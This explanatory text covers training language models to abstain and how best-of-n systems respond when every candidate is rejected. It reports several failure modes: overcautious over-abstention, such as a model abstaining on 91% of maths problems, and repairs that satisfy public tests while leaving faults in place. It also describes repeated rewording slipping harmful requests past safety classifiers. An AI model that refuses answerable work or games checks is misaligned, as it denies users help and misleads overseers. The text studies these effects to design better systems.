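Majority voting can select an abstention without a judge, provided that the model sometimes abstains. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TruthRL* on factual questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With more samples, the share of false answers fell and the shares of correct answers and abstentions rose. After training that rewarded only accuracy, the model almost never abstained, so voting could rarely select an abstention.

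### Rewards that make abstaining worthwhile

Developers can train a model to produce abstentions itself. They give +1 for a correct answer, −c for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

Guessing has a positive expected score only when p > c/(1 + c), where p is the probability of being correct and c is the penalty for a wrong answer. The usual reward for maths and factual questions has c = 0, so any guess with a chance of being correct is worth making. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates question-answering products with a penalty of 4, which puts it at 80%.

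If abstaining scores a instead of 0, the threshold becomes (a + c)/(1 + c). The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026), for example, offers the model +1 for a correct answer, +0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 70%.

Stating the rewards in a prompt may not be enough to make a model abstain when it should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, they should have answered only when they were more than 99% sure. Newer models may respond better.

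Mohamadi and colleagues then used the penalty as a training reward. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter model on hard problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The penalty of 1 removed five wrong answers and only one correct answer per 100 problems. The penalty of 10 removed almost nine wrong answers but also about 26 correct ones. The higher penalty makes sense only if a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one.

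### TruthRL

TruthRL uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose seven of eight rollouts give wrong answers and the eighth abstains. If the abstention were scored as a wrong answer, every reward would be −1 and the group would have no effect on the update. With the three-way reward, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer among seven wrong ones, so the group is useful for training even though it contains no correct answer.

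The group's average reward is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by eight. Abstaining therefore gets a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, a negative advantage when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, and zero advantage when they are equal. For example, a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers has an average of −0.625, so the abstention gets a positive advantage. Wei and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe every group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention.

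The models were trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. These are the CRAG results for the Llama model, which could also read retrieved documents.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL, three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-way reward led to half as many wrong answers as the two-way reward, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and gave wrong answers the other 15.5%, while the model trained with the two-way reward was wrong nearly every time.

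Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, and concluded that 0 was best.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

That conclusion depends on how many points an abstention earns. Under the correct-minus-wrong score it earns none, as under the neutral reward. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with the neutral reward scores 49.2. The reward should match what an abstention is worth to the people who use the system.

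### TIAR and rewards that depend on the question

*TruthRL* also tests a reward that depends on whether a question is within the model's knowledge. A question was labeled as beyond the model's knowledge if none of 256 sampled answers was correct, and abstaining on it earned +1. Adding this rule to the three-way reward lowered the average score over four benchmarks from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

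Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, update the estimate at every training step. They take the share of correct answers among the rollouts that attempted one, p̂, and add

1 − 2p̂

to the advantage of each abstention in the group. If every attempt fails, abstentions gain 1. If every attempt succeeds, they lose 1.

They tried changing the reward for abstaining directly, but this also shifts the group's average reward. On hard questions, a higher reward for abstaining therefore lowers the advantage of the rare correct answers. Average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%, so they instead adjust only the advantages of abstentions, after GRPO has computed them.

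The adjustment is zero at p̂ = 50%, where the ordinary three-way reward switches from discouraging abstention to encouraging it. TIAR therefore strengthens both effects without moving the threshold, which may explain why its results are so close to TruthRL's.

Pan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions, some of which a model should decline, for example because they have a false premise. The main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if the model abstains on most of the questions where it should and on few others. With the Llama model, TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets. If each method were equally likely to win on any dataset, TIAR would win on at least 17 about 36% of the time. Each result also comes from a single training run.

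According to the abstract, TIAR has the best F1 score in five of six categories. The main results support this only if ties count and TIAR needs to lead with only one of the two models in each category. TIAR ranked first alone in three of the 12 combinations of model and category, and tied for first in two.

### The October 2026 study of varying thresholds

A single model may need to be bold for some users and cautious for others. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, put a required confidence level τ in each prompt and scored the responses as follows:

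- 1 − τ for a correct answer
- −τ for a wrong answer
- 0 for an abstention

If p is the probability that an answer is correct and τ is the requested confidence threshold, answering earns p − τ on average, so it is better than abstaining when p > τ. Qwen3-14B was trained at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested at 0.65 and 0.85 on two sets of trivia and factual questions. Four versions of reinforcement learning were each run three times. They differed in how they grouped the rollouts and whether the reward depended on the requested threshold.

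They compared these with two ways of filtering the original model's answers. One used the model's own calibrated estimate of the probability that its answer was true. The other used a learned selector, a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 sampled answers labelled correct or incorrect. Both filters returned the answer only if its estimated chance of being correct was above τ.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | TriviaQA: points per 100 questions | NQ-Open: points per 100 questions |
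|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | −2.3 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and made fewer errors. On NQ-Open, which was not used to train or calibrate the selector, always abstaining scored higher than every method. The scoring counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a listed one, and a partial human review found some correct answers among those marked wrong. After these corrections, the selector scored −0.4, too close to zero to tell whether answering was worthwhile.

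The differences between the versions of reinforcement learning were too inconsistent across runs to show which changes helped. Each run used only 504 questions, so the experiment doesn't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning. The results do favour training a separate judge of correctness, at least with a small budget and familiar kinds of questions.

Terven and colleagues point to one difficulty in the reward. A correct answer always earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one, whatever τ is, so subtracting the group's average removes τ from the update when every rollout in the group is an answer. Only groups that contain an abstention provide information about the penalty for a mistake.

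A model that never abstains can't be rewarded for abstaining, so rewards alone won't teach it to start. A model that never refuses has the same problem and needs a safe reference response. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that supervised training on abstentions beforehand can help a model abstain when it should, if developers apply it carefully.

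### How a model can learn to abstain too often

The same problem arises in reverse when a model always abstains. Every rollout earns 0, so the reward no longer encourages the model to answer. TIAR doesn't help, because it makes no adjustment when a group contains no attempts. Only another part of the objective, such as a KL penalty towards a model that still answers, can get the model to answer again.

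In an experiment with logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a penalty of 20 made a small model abstain on everything. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but on only about 10% by step 300. It could recover because a few rollouts still contained answers.

Supervised training can also make a model abstain too often on unfamiliar tasks. One of Wei and colleagues' baselines, R-Tuning, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong before the training. After this training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of school maths problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% for the original model. TruthRL abstained on 2.7% of them and got 84.6% right, so learning to abstain on one kind of question doesn't have to ruin performance on another.

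Developers can look for over-abstention by checking how often the model answers a question correctly when it doesn't abstain. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses this measure to adapt the abstention reward to each question, since a high success rate suggests that the abstentions were unnecessary. The measure is undefined if the model abstains in every response to a question, so developers then have to check whether the model could answer that question before training.

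## What the system does after rejecting every candidate

A system that rejects every candidate can sample again, repair a failed candidate, return a fixed message, hand the request to another model, ask the user, escalate to a person or return nothing. Sampling again is the easiest to build, but it is safe only if the stopping test rarely passes a bad answer.

### Sampling again

The rejection itself triggers another round, and the cost is more generating and judging. Suppose the system draws one candidate at a time and returns the first one that passes. As before, p is the chance that a candidate is acceptable. Let t be the chance that an acceptable candidate passes and f the chance that an unacceptable one does. A single draw then passes with probability

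s = t·p + f·(1 − p)

A formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of a good result within N draws:

P(returns an acceptable answer) = (t·p / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of passing candidates that are acceptable, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The table uses p = 5%, t = 90% and f = 10%.

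| Attempts allowed | Returns an acceptable answer | Returns an unacceptable answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 4 | 14.6% | 30.7% | 54.7% |
| 16 | 29.3% | 61.8% | 9.0% |
| 64 | 32.1% | 67.9% | almost 0% |

Each new attempt is another chance for a bad answer to pass the test, as is each extra candidate in a larger best-of-n pool. Raising the threshold with each attempt lowers f, the rate at which bad answers pass, but also rejects more good answers.

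### What happens when tests are imperfect

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied resampling on short programming tasks. They used the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, to accept or reject programs, and much larger test suites to check whether the accepted programs worked. Weaker models' accepted programs were more often faulty. For many of these models, the share of accepted programs that worked was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would let them match it.

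They then scored a working program as 1 and returning nothing as 0, and gave a fixed penalty to a faulty program that passed the original tests. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free computing. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best.

A limit of five attempts is odd for a single prompt, because the share of good answers among those that pass is the same on every attempt, and so is the expected reward of a returned answer. If that reward is positive, the system should keep trying until an answer passes, and if it is negative, the system should never start. A limit in between makes sense only because prompts vary in difficulty and the system can't identify the hard ones. Suppose p is 60% for half of the prompts and 1% for the other half, with the same test as in the table. Of the answers that pass on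 the first attempt, 20% are unacceptable. By the fifth attempt, most of the easy prompts already have an answer, so 74% of the answers that pass on that attempt are unacceptable.

Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in maths. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed to pass an automatic check, then asked people to re-check solutions that had passed.

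| Attempts needed | Wrong according to people | Wrong according to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 12.6% |

Some of these solutions probably reached the right number through faulty reasoning, which matters more for training data than for a user who only wants the number. As the last column shows, developers who audit their tests with a language model may miss many errors. This model missed about three quarters of the errors that people found.

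Iyengar's experiments confirm that imperfect tests limit resampling, but one result seems to contradict the earlier study. The original HumanEval tests passed only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but it measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues mainly compare the share of passing programs that are wrong. The two results can both be true because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but tests catch a smaller share of them. A developer who switches to a better model therefore has to measure f again.

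Adding judges doesn't reliably lower f either. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Replacing a single call with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine calls improved accuracy by as much as 4.8 points.

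These limits disappear if f is zero, as with a proof checker, and matter little if f is very small. Wrong programs rarely passed the public tests for programming-contest problems. In Iyengar's simulations of those problems, stopping at the first accepted program and using the freed compute on unsolved problems raised success by about half a point.

### Repairing a failed candidate

A fresh sample makes no use of what the judge found wrong with the earlier ones. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, propose a method called Verify–Repair–Reselect, which does:

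1. The system lists the requirements of the task before it looks at any candidate.
2. A language model marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown for each candidate, and cites evidence such as a failed public test. The system multiplies the scores for the necessary requirements, so one low score pulls down the total.
3. Repair starts if the best total is below 0.5, or if at least three verdicts on necessary requirements are "unknown".
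4. The model writes three new candidates: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up and a fresh solution with a different approach. Its prompts include the diagnosis but treat the reported faults as things to re-check.
5. The system discards duplicates and any new program that doesn't compile or fails a public test. The judge then chooses between the survivors and the original winner.

Tomihari and Ichikawa compared Verify–Repair–Reselect with a method that only ranks the original pool, using two models on eight benchmarks. Verify–Repair–Reselect did better in 9 of the 16 settings, tied in 4 and did worse in 3. Most gains were small. The largest, 4.04 points on a GPQA subset, is about eight questions, and a gain of 2.50 points on AMC, a maths competition, is one problem. Tomihari and Ichikawa don't claim statistical significance. The two methods also judge candidates differently,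 so repair may not explain the whole difference.

The clearest evidence for repair comes from 1,055 coding problems in LiveCodeBench, where each pool had five candidates.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing pools | 117 | 215 |
| Failing pools that ended with a correct program | 18 | 7 |
| Pools with a correct candidate that ended with a wrong program | 18 | 8 |

No method that only ranks the original candidates could have solved any of the problems in the second row. But the system lost as many problems, or slightly more, by choosing a wrong program when a correct one was available. It also returned a wrong program for 99 of Gemma's failing pools and 208 of Qwen's.

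A repair requires up to three more candidates and a second round of judging. Repair can fail because the diagnosis is wrong, or because the model fixes what the public tests check and leaves the real fault in place. Repaired candidates also give an imperfect judge more chances to make a mistake, just as new samples do.

Repair can also supply training data for problems on which every sample fails. Rao and colleagues sample two solutions per maths problem. If both are wrong, the model sees a failed attempt and the correct answer, and writes a correction. The system then removes the final answer from the correction and keeps the correction only if the model reaches the same answer from the remaining reasoning. The correction becomes the chosen response in a preference pair, and the failed attempt becomes the rejected one.

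A Llama model trained this way averaged 22.2 on five maths benchmarks, compared with 20.7 when trained on pairs mined from 16 samples. But training on pairs from two samples without any repair gave 21.7, so most of the advantage came from sampling less.

### Returning a fixed message

A fixed message such as "I can't help with that" suits requests that the system has rejected for safety or has run out of attempts to answer. It takes almost no compute and, unlike a refusal placed in the pool, doesn't have to outrank other candidates. But if the judge has wrongly rejected a good answer, the user gets the fixed message instead. It can also be the wrong message for the request. Someone who asks about Einstein's second Nobel Prize would learn more from "I couldn't find a reliable answer".

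*LaMDA* (2022) describes an early Google dialogue system that generates several responses, filters them for safety, grounds them in an outside knowledge source, and then ranks them by quality. Because the filter comes before the ranking, an unsafe response can't be selected for its quality. If the filter rejects every response, the ranking step receives an empty list, and the developer has to decide what the system should do. LaMDA used a single model for these tasks, though, and a model might overlook the kinds of harm it tends to produce.

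### Handing over to another model

A second model can help when the failures are specific to the first. Early examples come from machine translation, where models sometimes hallucinate text that has little to do with the source. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes a system that runs a detector requiring little computation on each translation and tries to replace the ones it flags. The best detector was the probability the model assigned to its own translation, which takes no extra computation.

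*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) tested a different model as the fallback. When the fallback came from the same family as the original model, it was better at correcting translations that repeated the same phrase than those detached from the source. The study therefore also tested fallbacks from outside the family, including ChatGPT.

A model from another family may still fail on the same prompts. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on 128 maths problems and found a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. On 38 of the problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models added 1.6 points of accuracy, but would have added 5 if their failures had been independent.

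Some AI companies now sell fallbacks as a product feature. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developer documentation from 2026, covers Claude models with safety classifiers that can decline a request. Developers can name up to three fallback models to try in order, or let Anthropic choose one. For example, a request declined on Claude Fable 5 can go to Claude Opus 4.8. A best-of-n system could use the same arrangement when it rejects every candidate, although the trigger here is a classifier's decision about one request or response.

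The fallback may be a less capable model, since Anthropic adjusts the safeguards to what each model can do. If every model declines, the user gets the last refusal. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the refusal that came before it. For about an hour after a handover, even harmless requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model. Developers pay for the fallback's answer and sometimes for the declined attempt.

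Streaming causes another problem. If the classifier is triggered after the first model has started to answer, the text already on the user's screen stays there and the fallback model continues from it. A best-of-n system can avoid this by showing nothing until selection is finished.

### Asking the user

When the request itself causes the failure, the best response is to ask the user a question. If someone asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, neither more samples nor a better model will produce a correct year. Replying "He won one, for 1921. Is that the one you mean?" clears up the mistake in a few seconds. Knowing when to ask is hard, because a judge that outputs only "rejected" doesn't distinguish a false premise from a weak set of answers.

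Users can also decide what to do after a safety rejection. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users can turn off automatic model switching. With switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

Letting users reword a rejected request helps people whose harmless requests set off the classifier, but it also gives someone who wants a phishing email another attempt. Because the classifier is imperfect, each rewording is another chance for it to accept a harmful output by mistake, and these errors can accumulate just as they can when the system retries on its own. A limit on the system's retries won't prevent this unless it also counts the user's.

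### Escalating to a person

Escalating to a person makes sense when a mistake would have serious consequences and a qualified reviewer is available. It takes the reviewer's time, and it fails if reviewers get more cases than they can check carefully.

Google's program-repair system shows how filters can save reviewers' time. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that writes patches for bugs in Google's code. Engineers have to review a patch before it goes into the code, so the system tries to show them only promising ones:

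- Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and estimates the chance of a successful fix. The system skips bugs below 50%.
- After the agent has written a patch, the system runs existing tests. A language model then describes what a good fix should do, judges the patch against that description and gives a confidence score.

The table shows the results for 174 bugs reported by people. A patch counted as successful if it passed a test that the agent had not seen.

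| Filters | Bugs left | Average success rate of a patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Skip unpromising bugs | 39 | 21% |
| Also drop patches judged incorrect | 33 | 29% |
| Also require a top-25% confidence score | 25 | 35% |
| Also require a top-10% confidence score | 12 | 53% |

The strictest patch filter also reached 29% without the bug filter. On 198 crashes reported by machines, it raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%.

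Reviewers see fewer bad patches, but the system also fixes fewer bugs. The agent had fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and Cambronero and colleagues' figures imply that the bug filter kept only about 17 of those. The 53% is also based on only 12 bugs.

The bug filter improved the results even though the patch judge receives the same bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that a judge is more lenient when it evaluates a finished patch. If so, a system should make part of the decision before it generates any candidates.

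Engineers in this system review patches that passed the filters, and the skipped bugs presumably stay on their ordinary to-do list. Reviewers who were sent the rejected pools instead would face harder cases, and the system should tell them that the judge rejected every candidate. Showing them several options may also help. For one group of bugs with a good test, there was a 74% chance that at least one of four patches that passed the test was acceptable. A single patch was acceptable 50% of the time, or 62% after the strictest version of the filter in the table.

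### Returning nothing

Returning nothing is the natural choice when the output goes to another program that can continue without it. It also suits training data, where a missing example usually does less damage than a bad one.

A system that can reject every candidate loses the acceptable answers that its judge wrongly rejects. Iyengar measured this loss on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, filtering the patches through a language-model judge lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. That measure doesn't count the benefit of withholding bad patches, so it shows only what the filter loses.

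The reason for an empty result can also be unclear. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software for testing models, warns that a refusal typically scores zero, just like a failed attempt at the task. An analyst could then mistake a model that refused the task for one that couldn't do it. Inspect can report refusals as errors, but by default the first error stops the whole evaluation, so users may also have to set it to continue. A best-of-n system needs a similar explicit result for "no acceptable candidate", separate from a crash or an empty answer.

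### Choosing by expected cost

Which action is best depends on how likely the top candidate is to be unacceptable and how much harm it would do. Let q be that probability, H the harm from an unacceptable answer, B the benefit of an acceptable one and F the net cost of the best fallback. The system should return the winner only if

q·H − (1 − q)·B < F

The left side is the expected harm minus the expected benefit. Solving for q gives the highest risk worth taking:

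q < (B + F) / (B + H)

With B = 1 and F = 0, as in Stroebl and colleagues' scoring, this is the same as the rule for whether to guess when wrong answers are penalized.

The table applies the rule to a subject line for an office newsletter and a drug dose for a hospital patient. The numbers are invented, and all are in minutes of someone's time.

| | Subject line | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of an acceptable answer (B) | 2 | 5 |
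| Harm of an unacceptable answer (H) | 1 | 10,000 |
| Fallback | Leave the field empty | Ask a pharmacist |
| Cost of the fallback (F) | 0 | 10 |
| Highest risk worth taking | 67% | 0.15% |

A subject line with a 60% chance of being bad is still worth showing. A bad one loses the editor one minute, since it can be deleted, and a good one saves two, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 minutes, a small gain. A wrong dose counts as a loss of 10,000 minutes and a correct one saves five. Even with only a 1% chance of the dose being wrong, the expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 − 0.99 × 5, or about 95 minutes, so the system should ask the pharmacist.

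The value of q has to be the probability that the output is unacceptable given the judge's verdict, not the system's overall error rate. In Rho and Lee's film-review test, about 19% of the best-of-32 winners were unacceptable, but among winners that scored below zero, 71% were. The estimate of harm also has to include harm to people other than the user. A phishing email may be exactly what the user wants, but it harms its victims.

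Another round of sampling can be compared with the other options by adding the computing it uses to the expected loss from whatever the system does afterwards. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) describes a controller that chooses between the judge's top-ranked answer, a fallback answer and more computing. The controller estimates each option's chance of success and subtracts a penalty for computing. On maths problems, it did as well as a majority vote over 48 candidates with 45% less computing. But a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, so withholding an answer never scores better than giving a wrong one. The fallback on those problems is the majority vote, which is also wrong when every candidate is wrong.

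### Why returning the best rejected candidate restores the fault

Some systems check the winner against a threshold and, if it fails, return it anyway. Written out, the rule is:

- If the top candidate passes, return the top candidate.
- If it fails, return the top candidate.

Both lines give the same output, so the threshold doesn't change what the user sees. If the system samples again before stopping, the result is ordinary best-of-n with a larger n.

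If none of the repairs passes screening, Verify–Repair–Reselect returns the original winner, even when that candidate's low score triggered the repair. Rho and Lee's procedure has the same flaw if the developer chooses to return the best candidate after the last batch.

A rejected winner is sometimes worth returning. In Rho and Lee's test, 62% of the winners that their guardrail rejected were acceptable, which would be good enough for a subject line. But if that rate is good enough for the task, the threshold was too strict, and the developer should lower it based on the expected harm from accepting bad outputs and rejecting good ones. The system can also return the winner with a warning if users can act on it, as an editor can by checking a doubtful fact. A warning doesn't protect the target of a phishing email, because it is shown to the person who requested the email.
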